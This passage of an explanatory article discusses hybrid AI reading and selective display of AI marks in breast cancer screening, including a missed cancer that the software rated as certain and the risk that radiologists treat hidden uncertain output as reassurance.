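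This works only if the software can identify when its result might be wrong. Gommers and her colleagues are developing methods to predict this. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a related approach, in which AI would read an examination alone when it classes its result as certain, and radiologists would read the rest. The article shows the examination of a 52-year-old woman whose cancer this approach would have missed. The software gave her a malignancy score of 30 and classed that result as certain. The first radiologist had also judged the breast normal, but the second was suspicious, and the screening programme recalled her.

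Hybrid reading does not show how clinicians respond to hidden output, because the AI and the radiologist read different examinations. With selective display, the radiologist reads every image, and a missing mark could mean that the software found nothing or was unsure. A radiologist who assumes it found nothing will be reassured about the cases where it was unsure, which are among those that most need her attention.

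If software marks 80 of 100 cancers and a hospital hides the 10 least certain of those marks, 30 cancers would have no mark instead of 20. If radiologists responded to those 10 additional unmarked cancers as the British readers did to cancers the software missed, they would miss about three that they would have found without any software.

A hospital could avoid the ambiguity by showing a note that the AI is uncertain. This might prompt a careful search, but if the note appeared often, radiologists could start to ignore it as they do other alerts. No published reader study seems to compare such a note with a blank screen. The Radboud researchers may provide some evidence, since AuntMinnie reports that their new studies use eye tracking to examine how radiologists search when the AI is uncertain.
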